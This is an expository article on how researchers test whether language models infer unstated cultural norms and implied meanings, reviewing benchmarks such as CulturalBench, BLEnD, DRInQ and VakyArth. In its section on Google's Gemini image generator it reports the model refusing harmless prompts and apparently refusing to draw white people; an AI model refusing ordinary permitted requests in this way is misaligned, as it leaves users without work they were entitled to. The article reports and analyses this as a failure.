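# Testing whether AI models act correctly when the cultural context is left unstated

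## What it means for the right answer to depend on unstated culture

A cultural norm is a group's shared expectation about what behaviour is appropriate in a given situation. People who share a norm rarely mention it, because they don't need to. When they ask an AI system for a message, a booking or advice, they often leave out the custom that the right reply depends on. In recent years, researchers have built various tests of whether language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text) can infer what the user left out.

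In the United States, for example, diners normally tip, so a listener can infer from "I didn't leave a tip" that the speaker was unhappy with the meal or the service. Where tipping is optional, the listener can infer almost nothing from the same sentence. Leaving a tip is routine for an American, but a diner who tips where it is optional was probably pleased.

Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, start from this example and measure how often such differences occur. They collected 900 short passages, most of them built around a customary behaviour, and paired each with three statements. Crowd workers in the United States and in India judged how likely each statement was to be true, given the passage. The two groups gave different labels to about 30% of the pairs on which each group had a majority view. That figure overstates how often culture changes the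 meaning of ordinary sentences, because Huang and Yang looked for customs that differ between the two countries. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the labels differed for only 10% on a set of 50 ambiguous passages that cultural knowledge could not resolve.

### Five steps to a correct action

Suppose a user in Ohio writes to an assistant, "Dinner was $140 for two and I didn't leave a tip. Can you write a review of the place?" A sensible assistant would infer that the evening went badly and ask what happened before writing anything. It has to do five things to get there, and it can fail at any one of them even if it can do the others.

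1. Notice that culture matters. The remark about the tip has a meaning that depends on local custom. An assistant that treats it as bookkeeping will write a cheerful review, even if it could have recited American tipping rates on request.
2. Infer the relevant context. The message names no country, so the assistant must work one out from cues, meaning details that hint at the culture or the norm without stating it. The dollar sign is a weak cue. Australia uses dollars too, tipping is optional there, and an assistant that settles on Australia will read nothing into the missing tip.
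3. Recall the norm. An assistant may correctly place the dinner in the United States and still have the custom wrong, believing, say, that Americans tip only for outstanding service. The missing tip then looks like a verdict of "average".
4. Decide whether the norm applies here. Say the user mentioned earlier that the restaurant had already added a 20% service charge. The assistant remembers the American custom correctly, but the missing tip is no longer a complaint, and a scathing review would now be the mistake.
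5. Act, hedge or ask. An assistant can get everything so far right and then spoil it by inventing a rude waiter. The user never explained what went wrong. Asking costs one line. Hedging would mean a draft that is critical in tone and leaves a gap for the details.

Some evaluators score two parts of step four separately: whether a norm applies to an action (applicability) and, if it does, whether the action follows it (conformity).

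Real models do fail at one step while succeeding at others. Huang and Yang gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, three tasks: answering a quiz on 40 customs, listing the customs that bear on a passage, and revising a judgement after the prompt had supplied the custom. On tipping, both models scored perfectly on the quiz and the listing, but GPT-3.5 got only 50% of the revisions right and GPT-4 got 70%. Both could identify the norm and connect it to the passage, but could not reliably work out what followed from it. On customs around a first paycheck, GPT-3.5 answered the quiz correctly for both countries but never listed the custom as relevant.

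Those per-custom figures rest on very few items (a single quiz question per country, and on average about a dozen passage–statement pairs in the evaluation set), so the averages over all 40 customs are safer:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, American customs | 93% | 98% |
| Quiz, Indian customs | 79% | 93% |
| Listing the relevant custom | 62% | 88% |
| Revising the judgement | 68% | 71% |

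Both models are long obsolete, and so are their results. The design is still worth copying because it shows where the errors came from, which an overall score would have hidden. But it skips step two, inferring the culture, because Huang and Yang removed names and countries from the passages and specified the culture in the prompt where they needed it.

Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) make a similar but broader complaint in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*. They want evaluators to test "cultural reasoning", the ability to recognise culture-specific values and norms and adjust the output to what an individual user expects. They argue that most existing evaluations test factual recall or generic safety. In terms of the five steps, the field had put most of its effort into step three.

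Step five deserves more credit than it usually gets, because holding back can be the competent thing to do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) borrows a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, calls an old college friend without hesitating. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where a former exchange student called Kisho lives, she would have hesitated, unsure whether he would welcome an unexpected call or feel obliged to entertain her. Martha has noticed that culture matters and knows which culture applies, but she doesn't know its norm for such calls and is aware that she doesn't.

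### Norms, hints and misunderstandings

Leibo and colleagues use the story in a general theory of appropriateness, which guides people by prescribing some conduct, dress and speech and ruling out the rest. They call a behaviour normative when a group's settled pattern of sanctions, meaning signals of approval or disapproval, encourages it or discourages its opposite. For testing, negative sanctions matter most, such as the frown or rebuke that follows a violation. Appropriateness depends on context, which includes the situation and people's roles as well as the culture. It is also arbitrary, because the group could have settled on something else. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. An outsider can't work out the right number from general good sense, so a model must either have learned the norm or find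 it in the cues. Appropriate behaviour isn't necessarily good, and Leibo and colleagues point out that slave societies had their own standards of appropriate conduct. A test of cultural appropriateness therefore measures agreement with a group's expectations, which is narrower than ethics.

The tipping example also depends on how a sentence can convey more than its words mean. In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) imagines a driver who says he is out of petrol and a passer-by who answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver takes that as part of the message. Grice called a meaning that a speaker suggests without literally saying it an implicature. Working it out, which linguists call pragmatic inference, draws on the words, the setting,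 background knowledge and an assumption that the speaker is cooperating (being truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough). Both parties must also assume that they share all this, and that assumption fails when an American remark about tips reaches a reader in India. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction. For example, "I didn't leave a tip, they add it to the bill" withdraws the implied complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry sets out the main objections, including that Grice's principles predict implicatures that don't occur and often fail to identify a specific one. Some critics hold that many implicatures are themselves customs, in the way that wearing a sari is customary in India and not in Mongolia. If they are right, a model can't derive every implicature from general principles and has to learn many of them culture by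 culture.

In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas divided the resulting misunderstandings into two kinds. A pragmalinguistic failure concerns the force of the words. *Politeness Strategies in Permission-Asking Speech Acts*, a study of native and second-language speakers of English, links it to learners who translate directly from their first language. Huang and Yang's data include a possible example, in which someone asks a woman whether violence is a common issue and she replies, "No, it's common." An American reader takes the "no" as disagreement, whereas Huang and Yang explain the Indian reading as politeness, a way of sparing the other person embarrassment even though the reply contradicts itself. In a sociopragmatic failure, the person understands the words but misjudges the social situation, for instance how much deference someone expects or how large a favour is. An assistant might understand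 that a missing tip is a complaint and still advise a junior employee to leave none at a client dinner because the soup was cold. Better language skills would help with interpreting the woman's "no" but would do little to prevent the bad advice about the tip.

### Google's image generator, February 2024

Misjudged context also embarrassed Google publicly in February 2024, when it paused the part of its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that the system had produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users were also angry that it seemed to refuse to draw white people.

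Raghavan (2024), then the senior vice president in charge, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

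For the dog walker, a varied set of people is a reasonable default, meaning what a model assumes when the prompt gives no cue. A request for Vikings does contain a cue, and few people would think to add what Vikings looked like. Raghavan's wording suggests that the failure was at step four, where the model applied a generally sensible rule to cases it didn't fit. His account leaves open whether the model missed the historical setting or detected it but followed its tuning anyway. The case is slightly atypical because the context determined a historical fact rather than a social norm, but the structure is the same. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff remedies that included "robust evals and red-teaming", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). "Evals" are evaluations, and they are difficult to build for unstated context.

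### How the tests work, and how they go wrong

A common design compares two versions of a question. In the explicit condition the prompt names the culture or the norm. In the implicit condition the model has to infer it from cues. The explicit–implicit gap is how much better a model does when the prompt names the culture than when it only implies it. (Leibo and colleagues use "implicit norm" for something different, a norm that nobody can put precisely into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A test's implicit condition can perfectly well concern a written law.)

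Naming the culture doesn't always help. Huang and Yang asked GPT-4 which of two statements was more plausible. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4 agreed with the American annotators 68% of the time and with the Indian annotators 59%. That looks like an American default, though some of the gap may be noise, since the Indian annotators also agreed less among themselves. When the prompt pointed GPT-4 to India, its agreement with the Indian annotators fell to 53%.

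Implicit questions are hard to write because the cues must be sufficient without being obvious. Each scenario in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) has a hidden local constraint. The prompt never states the constraint and contains no trigger words, but a reader from the region must be able to infer it. Fifty-seven recruits from 37 countries, all current or recent residents of the regions concerned, checked whether the scenarios met this requirement.

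Item leakage occurs when a question's wording gives away the norm or answer that the model is supposed to infer. For example, "I didn't leave a tip, which is rude here" states the tipping norm, so the model doesn't need to know it already. *CRISP* (2026), a project on training models to behave properly in culturally specific situations, screens for scenarios that reveal the norm "directly or near-directly". Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies, so the model can answer from memory. Huang and Yang put their dataset on a public website in 2023, so any newer model may have trained on it.

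Evaluators often grade open-ended answers with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies. The judge in *CRISP* receives the intended norm along with the scenario and the answer. This is sensible, because a judge relying on its own knowledge could have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is grading. The judge gives a 0 or 1 on each of five points, including whether the proposed action is appropriate and whether the model's inferred norm matches the intended one. Under its instructions, a country name alone is not sufficient evidence for a norm.

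All these problems concern construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability the test is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing, where, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), it was used for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities the same way, as something nobody can measure directly, only estimate from scores. A quiz on tipping and wedding gifts may be a fair measure of step three, but it would have poor construct validity as a test of "cultural awareness", because GPT-4 got at least 93% on such a quiz for both countries and then drew the wrong inference 29% of the time.

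## Quizzes and surveys that name the culture

The most common tests of cultural competence name the culture, so the model doesn't have to infer it. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Most treated culture either as knowledge (customs and facts that a model can recall) or as preference (attitudes that a survey can measure). The reviewers chose the 20 by hand and didn't cover the whole field, but they favoured widely cited tests.

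The knowledge quiz *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" and offers four options, including tissues (correct) and a book. This item tests the third of the five steps, recalling the norm. The question names the country and makes it obvious that a custom is at stake, and the model never has to act on the answer.

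A value survey has no correct answers. Sociologists compare countries using items such as "How important is God in your life?", which the model answers with a number from 1 to 10. If the researcher tells the model to answer as an average Egyptian, the item tests a version of step three, whether the model knows what Egyptians tend to believe. If the prompt names no country, the item measures the model's default. It then tests none of the five steps and doesn't show whether the model would notice a cue. Neither format has an implicit condition, so neither can measure an explicit–implicit gap.

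### Two quizzes about everyday customs

To build their quiz, Chiu and colleagues asked contributors to describe customs from daily life. An AI assistant turned each custom into a four-option question, which the contributor then tried on another AI system and revised to make it harder. Five people from the country or region checked each of more than 3,000 questions, and the researchers kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed. These questions cover 45 countries and regions.

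The test has two versions. In the Easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the Hard version, it judges each option true or false separately and earns credit only if it gets all four right. Two years ago, OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard, against 92.4% for people.

Chiu and colleagues suspect that models guess when they can see the options side by side. To show that guessing can work, they wrote a simple program that ignores the question and picks the option closest in meaning to the country's name, as chopsticks are to China. It got 40.4%, where random guessing would get 25%, which indicates a mild form of item leakage. The drop to 61.4% is weaker evidence of guessing than it looks, because a model that judged 88.5% of single options correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all four right only about 61% of the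 time. Chiu and colleagues also give the same human score for both versions, so it's unclear how much the stricter marking would lower a person's score. *CultureForest* (2026) offers a cleaner way to study format because each of its 5,378 items, from 53 countries and regions, comes in multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended form.

More worryingly, models do much worse on questions with several right answers. On the Hard version, they averaged 49.6% when one option was correct and 20.9% when more than one was, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points between the two types. For example, when asked what utensils Chinese people usually use, models tend to choose chopsticks and leave out the spoon. An assistant that recognizes only the most typical custom will misjudge anyone who follows another.

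In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested models on everyday facts that rarely appear on Wikipedia, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. They asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, usually five people per question, and then asked models in 13 languages. In the short-answer version, a reply counts as correct if it matches any local annotator's answer. The 16 models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Many errors were stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 repeatedly answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, whether or not it fitted the question.

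BLEnD's annotators didn't always agree. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five. Much of the quiz therefore records common habits, which are looser than norms.

### Scores for newer models

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and culture and ran a competition on it. The winning team averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got the same score with a simple prompt. The organisers focused their results on the new questions because developers may have tuned some models on the original ones, which have been public since 2024.

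Part of the shortfall comes from the marking. The organisers required an exact match after allowing for differences such as accents and word endings, so a correct answer in unexpected words could score zero. An LLM judge would accept more wordings, and it can mark short factual answers accurately. In *MSQA* (2026), a quiz of short cultural questions written in local languages, the LLM judge correctly marked 98% of a sample of 600 answers.

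Some stronger models have taken *PUMA* (2026), a Polish test that uses images. These are their scores on two of its topics:

| | History and culture | Contemporary life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 |

All five models do worse on contemporary life, which includes most unstated norms. The images may account for some of the difference, since a model that can describe a custom correctly can still misinterpret a photograph of it.

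Food remains difficult too. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), which also uses images, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 57.1% and Claude 4.6 scored 56.1%, compared with 25% for chance. When GPT-5 chose the wrong cuisine, its answer was in the right cultural family 17.9% of the time, about the same as the 18.1% expected from random errors.

### When weak language skills hide local knowledge

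In the SemEval competition, GPT-4.1 answered 60% of the questions about Ireland correctly in English but only 41% in Irish. For France it did better in the local language, with 79% in French and 67% in English. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons mix up how well a model handles a language with how much local knowledge it can reach through that language. The lower score in Irish therefore may not mean that the model has more knowledge of Ireland available in English.

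To separate the two, they gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions needed local knowledge, and for these the prompt named the country. The others were culturally neutral. Because the two sets might differ in difficulty, Zhang and colleagues converted the scores into abilities with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

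They then subtracted each model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. On neutral questions they call the result the GlobalGap, and it reflects language proficiency. On cultural questions they call it the LocalGap, which reflects proficiency and access to knowledge together. Subtracting one from the other leaves the knowledge part:

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

For Telugu and Nepali, the GlobalGap averaged −1.22. At that gap, a model with a 50% chance of answering a neutral question correctly in English has about a 23% chance in the local language. The LocalGap was only −0.27, which lowers a 50% chance to about 43%. Models still do better in English on the cultural questions, but by far less than their weak Telugu and Nepali would suggest. The KnowledgeGap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95, in favour of the local languages.

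The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. Even without correction, the strongest models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did better on cultural questions in the local language in most cases.

Translation may have inflated these figures. The neutral questions were originally in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so each set could have become slightly harder when translated, and both effects would raise the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers screened the English versions of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, so the advantage might differ when a model has to write its own answer.

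Developers should care which of the two causes produced a wrong answer in Telugu, because improving the model's Telugu might fix the error without teaching it any new customs.

### Value surveys and the cultural map

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such data to draw a cultural map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers place a model on the map by asking it ten of the survey's questions and reducing its answers to two coordinates, with the same statistical procedure they use for countries. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models this way and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

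Other researchers name a country and check whether the model can imitate it. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to play an average person from each of 20 countries and gave them a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on six dimensions of values. The models tended to give similar, middling answers for every country. This made India look like the best match, because real Indian scores are close to the international average. To correct for that, the researchers divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error for that country. A result above 1 means the models came closer to the country's real scores than guessing the average would have. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, but 15 of the 20 countries fell below 1.

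All such work assumes that a model's survey answers reflect something lasting about it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) split that assumption into three parts (stability, extrapolability and steerability) and tested each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Stability means that answers stay the same when the test changes in irrelevant ways. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

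The choice of answer options can even produce a striking finding. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives unequally by nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Training may have taught the model to choose the middle, so this doesn't prove that it is impartial, but it makes the original conclusion hard to defend.

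Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then regrouped them using fewer. With only a few dimensions, the new groupings matched the original ones little better than chance. The same was true of data from human respondents, so the problem lies in generalising from a narrow survey, whether people or models answer it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) is consistent with this, as models matched the human consensus well on some topics and poorly on others.

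Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. When told to do this, the models gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that the researchers optimised on half the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. By that measure, Nigerian opinion would usually be a better stand-in for Japanese opinion than a model told to answer as a Japanese person. Some of the distance may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which are naturally closer to each other. Khan and colleagues still see some value in surveying models and accept that all three assumptions may hold in particular cases.

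### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, worked out how much of this instability affects the cultural map. They put its ten questions to 12 models, ranging from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

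Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how much a set of answers varies. They measured σ_seed by asking the identical question ten times and changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in a model's output. They measured σ_prompt with 30 versions of the instruction, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen") with three tones. σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models that researchers want to interpret.

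When asked about the importance of God, Mistral-7B gave answers with a spread of 2.26 across seeds (σ_seed) and 3.74 across prompt wordings (σ_prompt), while the spread between models was 1.90. The ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16. With a σ_prompt of 3.74, rewording the instruction could move the model's answer from one end of the ten-point scale to the other.

Three of the 120 combinations had no ratio because of refusals. Llama 3.1-8B gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-focused model, gave no answer on national pride under any of the 30 instructions. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the remaining 117 combinations (42%) and above 2 in 14. The worst was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Using a large commercial model did not prevent high ratios, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so on only two.

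Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. The harshest tone, which Nguyen and Ahmad call combative, was not extreme. A typical instruction was to answer "directly and decisively".

The general Western tilt persisted through all this, though researchers can't trust the exact coordinates. Ten models answered completely enough to appear on the map, and with neutral wording all ten landed in its self-expressive half.

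The 42% figure needs careful interpretation. Adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper bound, and a more usual formula (the square root of the summed squares) would lower GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to 0.86. More importantly, σ_culture compares models only with each other, not with countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, σ_culture would shrink and the ratios would rise, even if every model stayed far from the Egyptian average. A high ratio therefore means that researchers can't reliably distinguish the model from other models on that question, though they might still be able to distinguish it from Egypt. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, are probably too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't vary its seed and had to record that noise as zero.

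Nguyen and Ahmad point out that even a ratio of zero wouldn't establish construct validity. A model can give the same number every time without the number reflecting anything about culture.

### The case for quizzes

Quizzes avoid much of this criticism because people who know the culture can check the answers. For example, five Singaporeans can confirm that people reserve seats with tissues, whereas there is no way to check a survey answer about how important God is to Mistral-7B. Chiu and colleagues base their argument for CulturalBench largely on such checking, and note that the creators of several earlier tests had verified only some of their finished questions, or none.

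Quizzes also find gaps that lead to real mistakes. Suppose a visitor to Singapore writes, "Every table is taken except one with a packet of tissues on it. Shall I grab it?" An assistant that doesn't know the tissues reserve the table will probably say yes. At best, it will suggest asking someone nearby in case the tissues mean something. An assistant must know the custom to answer correctly and reliably, but Huang and Yang's tipping results showed that knowing a custom isn't enough. A wrong quiz answer is therefore better evidence about behaviour than a right one, so quizzes are most useful where scores are still low, as with GPT-4.1's 31% on Arabic-language questions about Morocco.

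AlKhamissi and colleagues object that tests like these often treat a country as a single culture, a handful of annotators as its representatives and a majority vote as the truth. The objection applies to BLEnD, where annotators often split. CulturalBench largely avoids it by dropping every question on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. But that also removes the customs that people in the same country disagree about, where an assistant most needs to find out what the user does.

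## Tests of implied meaning in language and gesture

The meaning of a phrase can also depend on unstated customs, so some tests cover pragmatic inference. Researchers usually keep a sentence fixed, change the situation around it and ask the model what the speaker means. A model that relies on the words alone will give the same answer every time, even when the meaning changes.

Answering correctly can take two skills. General pragmatic skill is the ability to work out a speaker's point from the situation, as Grice's driver does with the garage. Linguists have formalised this reasoning, for instance in the Rational Speech Act model. Culture-specific skill is knowing what members of a group customarily mean by a phrase or gesture. A Tamil host who tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go" is inviting them to stay for a meal, and a listener who has never heard the expression would struggle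 to work that out from general principles.

### One question with several meanings

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, test mainly the general skill, using questions that people ask in everyday English. One of them is "Have you done your homework?" On its own this is a request for information, but in the right situation it implies something else:

| Situation | What the question implies |
|---|---|
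| A father sternly asks his daughter, who is gaming | Stop playing and do your homework |
| A panicked student asks her classmates | I haven't finished mine |
| Someone asks a pupil who has called to cancel a tutoring session | I doubt you've finished it |
| A teaching assistant asks after realising they posted the wrong assignment | I didn't want you to do that one |

A test item gives the model the question, one situation and five possible meanings. For the father and daughter, the options could be the four meanings in the table plus the literal one. Each of the five fits the question in some situation, so the model can't rule any out from the question alone. It has to use the father's sternness and the daughter's gaming to infer that he already suspects the answer.

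GPT-4o wrote most of the material. Arai and Ren gave it a question and a purpose, such as scolding or expressing regret, and it wrote a situation in which the question would serve that purpose. Some of the situations make the purpose too obvious. In one, an adult child "mockingly" asks a parent about dinner, which leaves little doubt that the question is an insult. Five people answered each item. Arai and Ren kept 819 items on which at least four of them agreed, and treated the majority's choice as correct even where GPT-4o had written the situation to fit a different answer.

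On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 12 models with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%, while people averaged 88%. The selection of items exaggerates this gap. Items were kept only if people agreed on them, so the human average could hardly fall below 80%. The hard items were also mostly ones where people disagreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning, which puts any model that interprets situations as GPT-4o does at a disadvantage. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

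When models went wrong, they often read too much into a detail. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" offers to carry some of a younger sibling's shopping. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Arai and Ren also report that models are better at inventing such situations than at interpreting them. Raters found GPT-4o's situations about as sensible as ones that people had written. They judged GPT-4o's more surprising in 37% of comparisons and the human ones more surprising in 22%. But interpreting is the harder task, because the reader has to find a purpose that the writer already knows. The scores for the two tasks are also close. In an ordinary sample of items, people chose the meaning GPT-4o had intended 81% of the time, and GPT-4o itself scored 82% as a reader on a somewhat different set.

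Arai and Ren describe their data as English-centric and don't expect it to generalise to non-Western settings. A high score would therefore show only that a model can follow hints among English speakers.

### From one-line replies to sitcom scenes

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces tests of implied meaning back to two simpler ones, both in English. The first, IMPPRES, is a 2020 dataset about what sentences imply or take for granted. In the second, a 2023 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues, models had to decide whether an indirect reply to a question meant yes or no. Models trained to follow instructions did much better than those without such training.

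*MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to German, Korean and Chinese, with 300 questions in each of these languages and in English. In one question, Emily asks Charlie why he has so many oranges and he replies, "My uncle lives in Florida." The model should infer that the uncle sent them. The oranges from Florida become wine from Freiburg in the German version, tangerines from Jeju Island in the Korean and raisins from Xinjiang in the Chinese. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 85% in English, 83% in German, 87% in Korean and 77% in Chinese.

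Adapting the details makes the questions fairer, but the inference stays the same, since the uncle always lives where the gift comes from. A model needs some local geography and the general skill of drawing such inferences, but it doesn't need to know how Germans and Koreans differ in the way they hint at things. Translation can also hide such differences. Park and colleagues, who translated their questions from Korean, introduce the topic with an interviewer who ends an interview by saying "There's the door." They explain it as a subtle hint that the candidate is free to leave, but many English speakers would feel thrown out.

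Speakers of different languages use even very common words differently. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) asked 320 native speakers about "this" and "that" and their Chinese equivalents. The English speakers reliably distinguished near objects from far ones but had trouble adopting another person's perspective. The Chinese speakers switched perspective easily and tolerated more ambiguity about far objects.

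Much stronger models have now taken tests of this kind. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, assembled 943 questions in English and the same number in Mandarin Chinese, on topics such as irony, deceit and indirect requests. Most are short, but 60 in each language use longer scenes from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 93% in both languages. On the sitcom scenes, it beat native speakers on five of the six tasks:

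| | Humour | Irony | Hints that break a conversational rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, English | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| Native speakers, English | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Chinese | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Native speakers, Chinese | 67% | 90% | 91% |

Only ten people took each version, so the human figures are rough. The scripts may also have been in Gemini's training data. Cao and colleagues condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names, but they kept the wording of the dialogue, and the correct answer to each humour question is the original punchline. Memory is a less convincing explanation for Gemini's score of 95% on the short Chinese scenarios, which Cao and colleagues newly adapted from English. It is now hard to argue that the best models lack general pragmatic skill.

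Weaker models did much better in one language than in the other. Cao and colleagues report that models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. In the first group, Gemini lost less than one point in Chinese, while Meta's three Llama models lost between 11 and 15. Even on the short scenarios, where the Chinese questions require the same inference as the English ones, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 78% to 66%. So a model can show a pragmatic skill in one language and fail to apply it in another. This failure may be due to weak Chinese and have little to do with customs. Zhang and colleagues used quizzes to separate the two causes, but PILAPS has no neutral questions for doing so.

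### Phrases with a customary meaning

VakyArth comes closer to testing culture-specific skill, because native speakers wrote its 578 items from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Singh and colleagues gave them to five models with downloadable weights, and all five failed on the Tamil invitation. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B took "wet your hands and go" as an instruction to go home and eat, while Sarvam 105B and Command A took it as advice about hygiene. (Whether a host really means such an invitation is a further problem, which arises with ritual offers in general.)

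In a Punjabi item, the speaker promises to bathe in the Ganges once their daughter is married. All five models predicted a trip to the river, but the phrase expresses relief at fulfilling a major parental duty. All five also interpreted an older relative's "You look quite thin" as mockery, but in Punjabi it is a conventional way of showing care.

Some other failures don't look cultural. In a Malayalam item, a father exclaims that he can't even breathe in this house, and every model took him literally. English speakers exaggerate in the same way, so a model with good general language skills should understand him. The more likely cause is the language or the script. Singh and colleagues used Latin letters throughout, because South Asians commonly type that way, and multiple-choice accuracy rose from 71% to 77% when they switched to the native scripts.

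Gemma 4 31B did best overall, with 86% on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 43% in a second format, which gives the model no interpretations to choose from. Instead, the model reads an utterance and a statement and decides whether the utterance supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a teacher tells Rahul that he has conquered a fort by passing his exam, and the model should reject the statement that he won a real fort. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored higher, at about 57%. The 43% score also suggests that the options in a multiple-choice test help the model by showing it that a non-literal reading exists.

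When a multiple-choice question had a clearly literal option, models chose it in 59% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Literal readings were also the most common error in PILAPS. In DRInQ, models made the opposite mistake and read too much into remarks. This may be because a word like "confidently" is a visible cue to look for an implied meaning, while an outsider would find no such cue in "wet your hands and go".

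VakyArth is a small test, with fewer than ten items on average for each combination of language, topic and format. One native speaker wrote the items for each language. The results don't include any of the strongest closed models, which may well interpret the Tamil invitation correctly.

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a study of Egyptian Arabic idioms, provides cleaner evidence that general pragmatic skill doesn't guarantee culture-specific skill, because the language stays the same throughout. It gave 22 models three two-option tasks on the same 150 idioms. In the first, the model chose the correct explanation of an idiom. In the second, it did the same but also saw a sentence containing the idiom. The third tested use by having the model choose the idiom that fitted a sentence.

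| | Explanation | Explanation, with sentence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84% | 97% | 65% |
| Average of 22 models | 79% | 89% | 64% |

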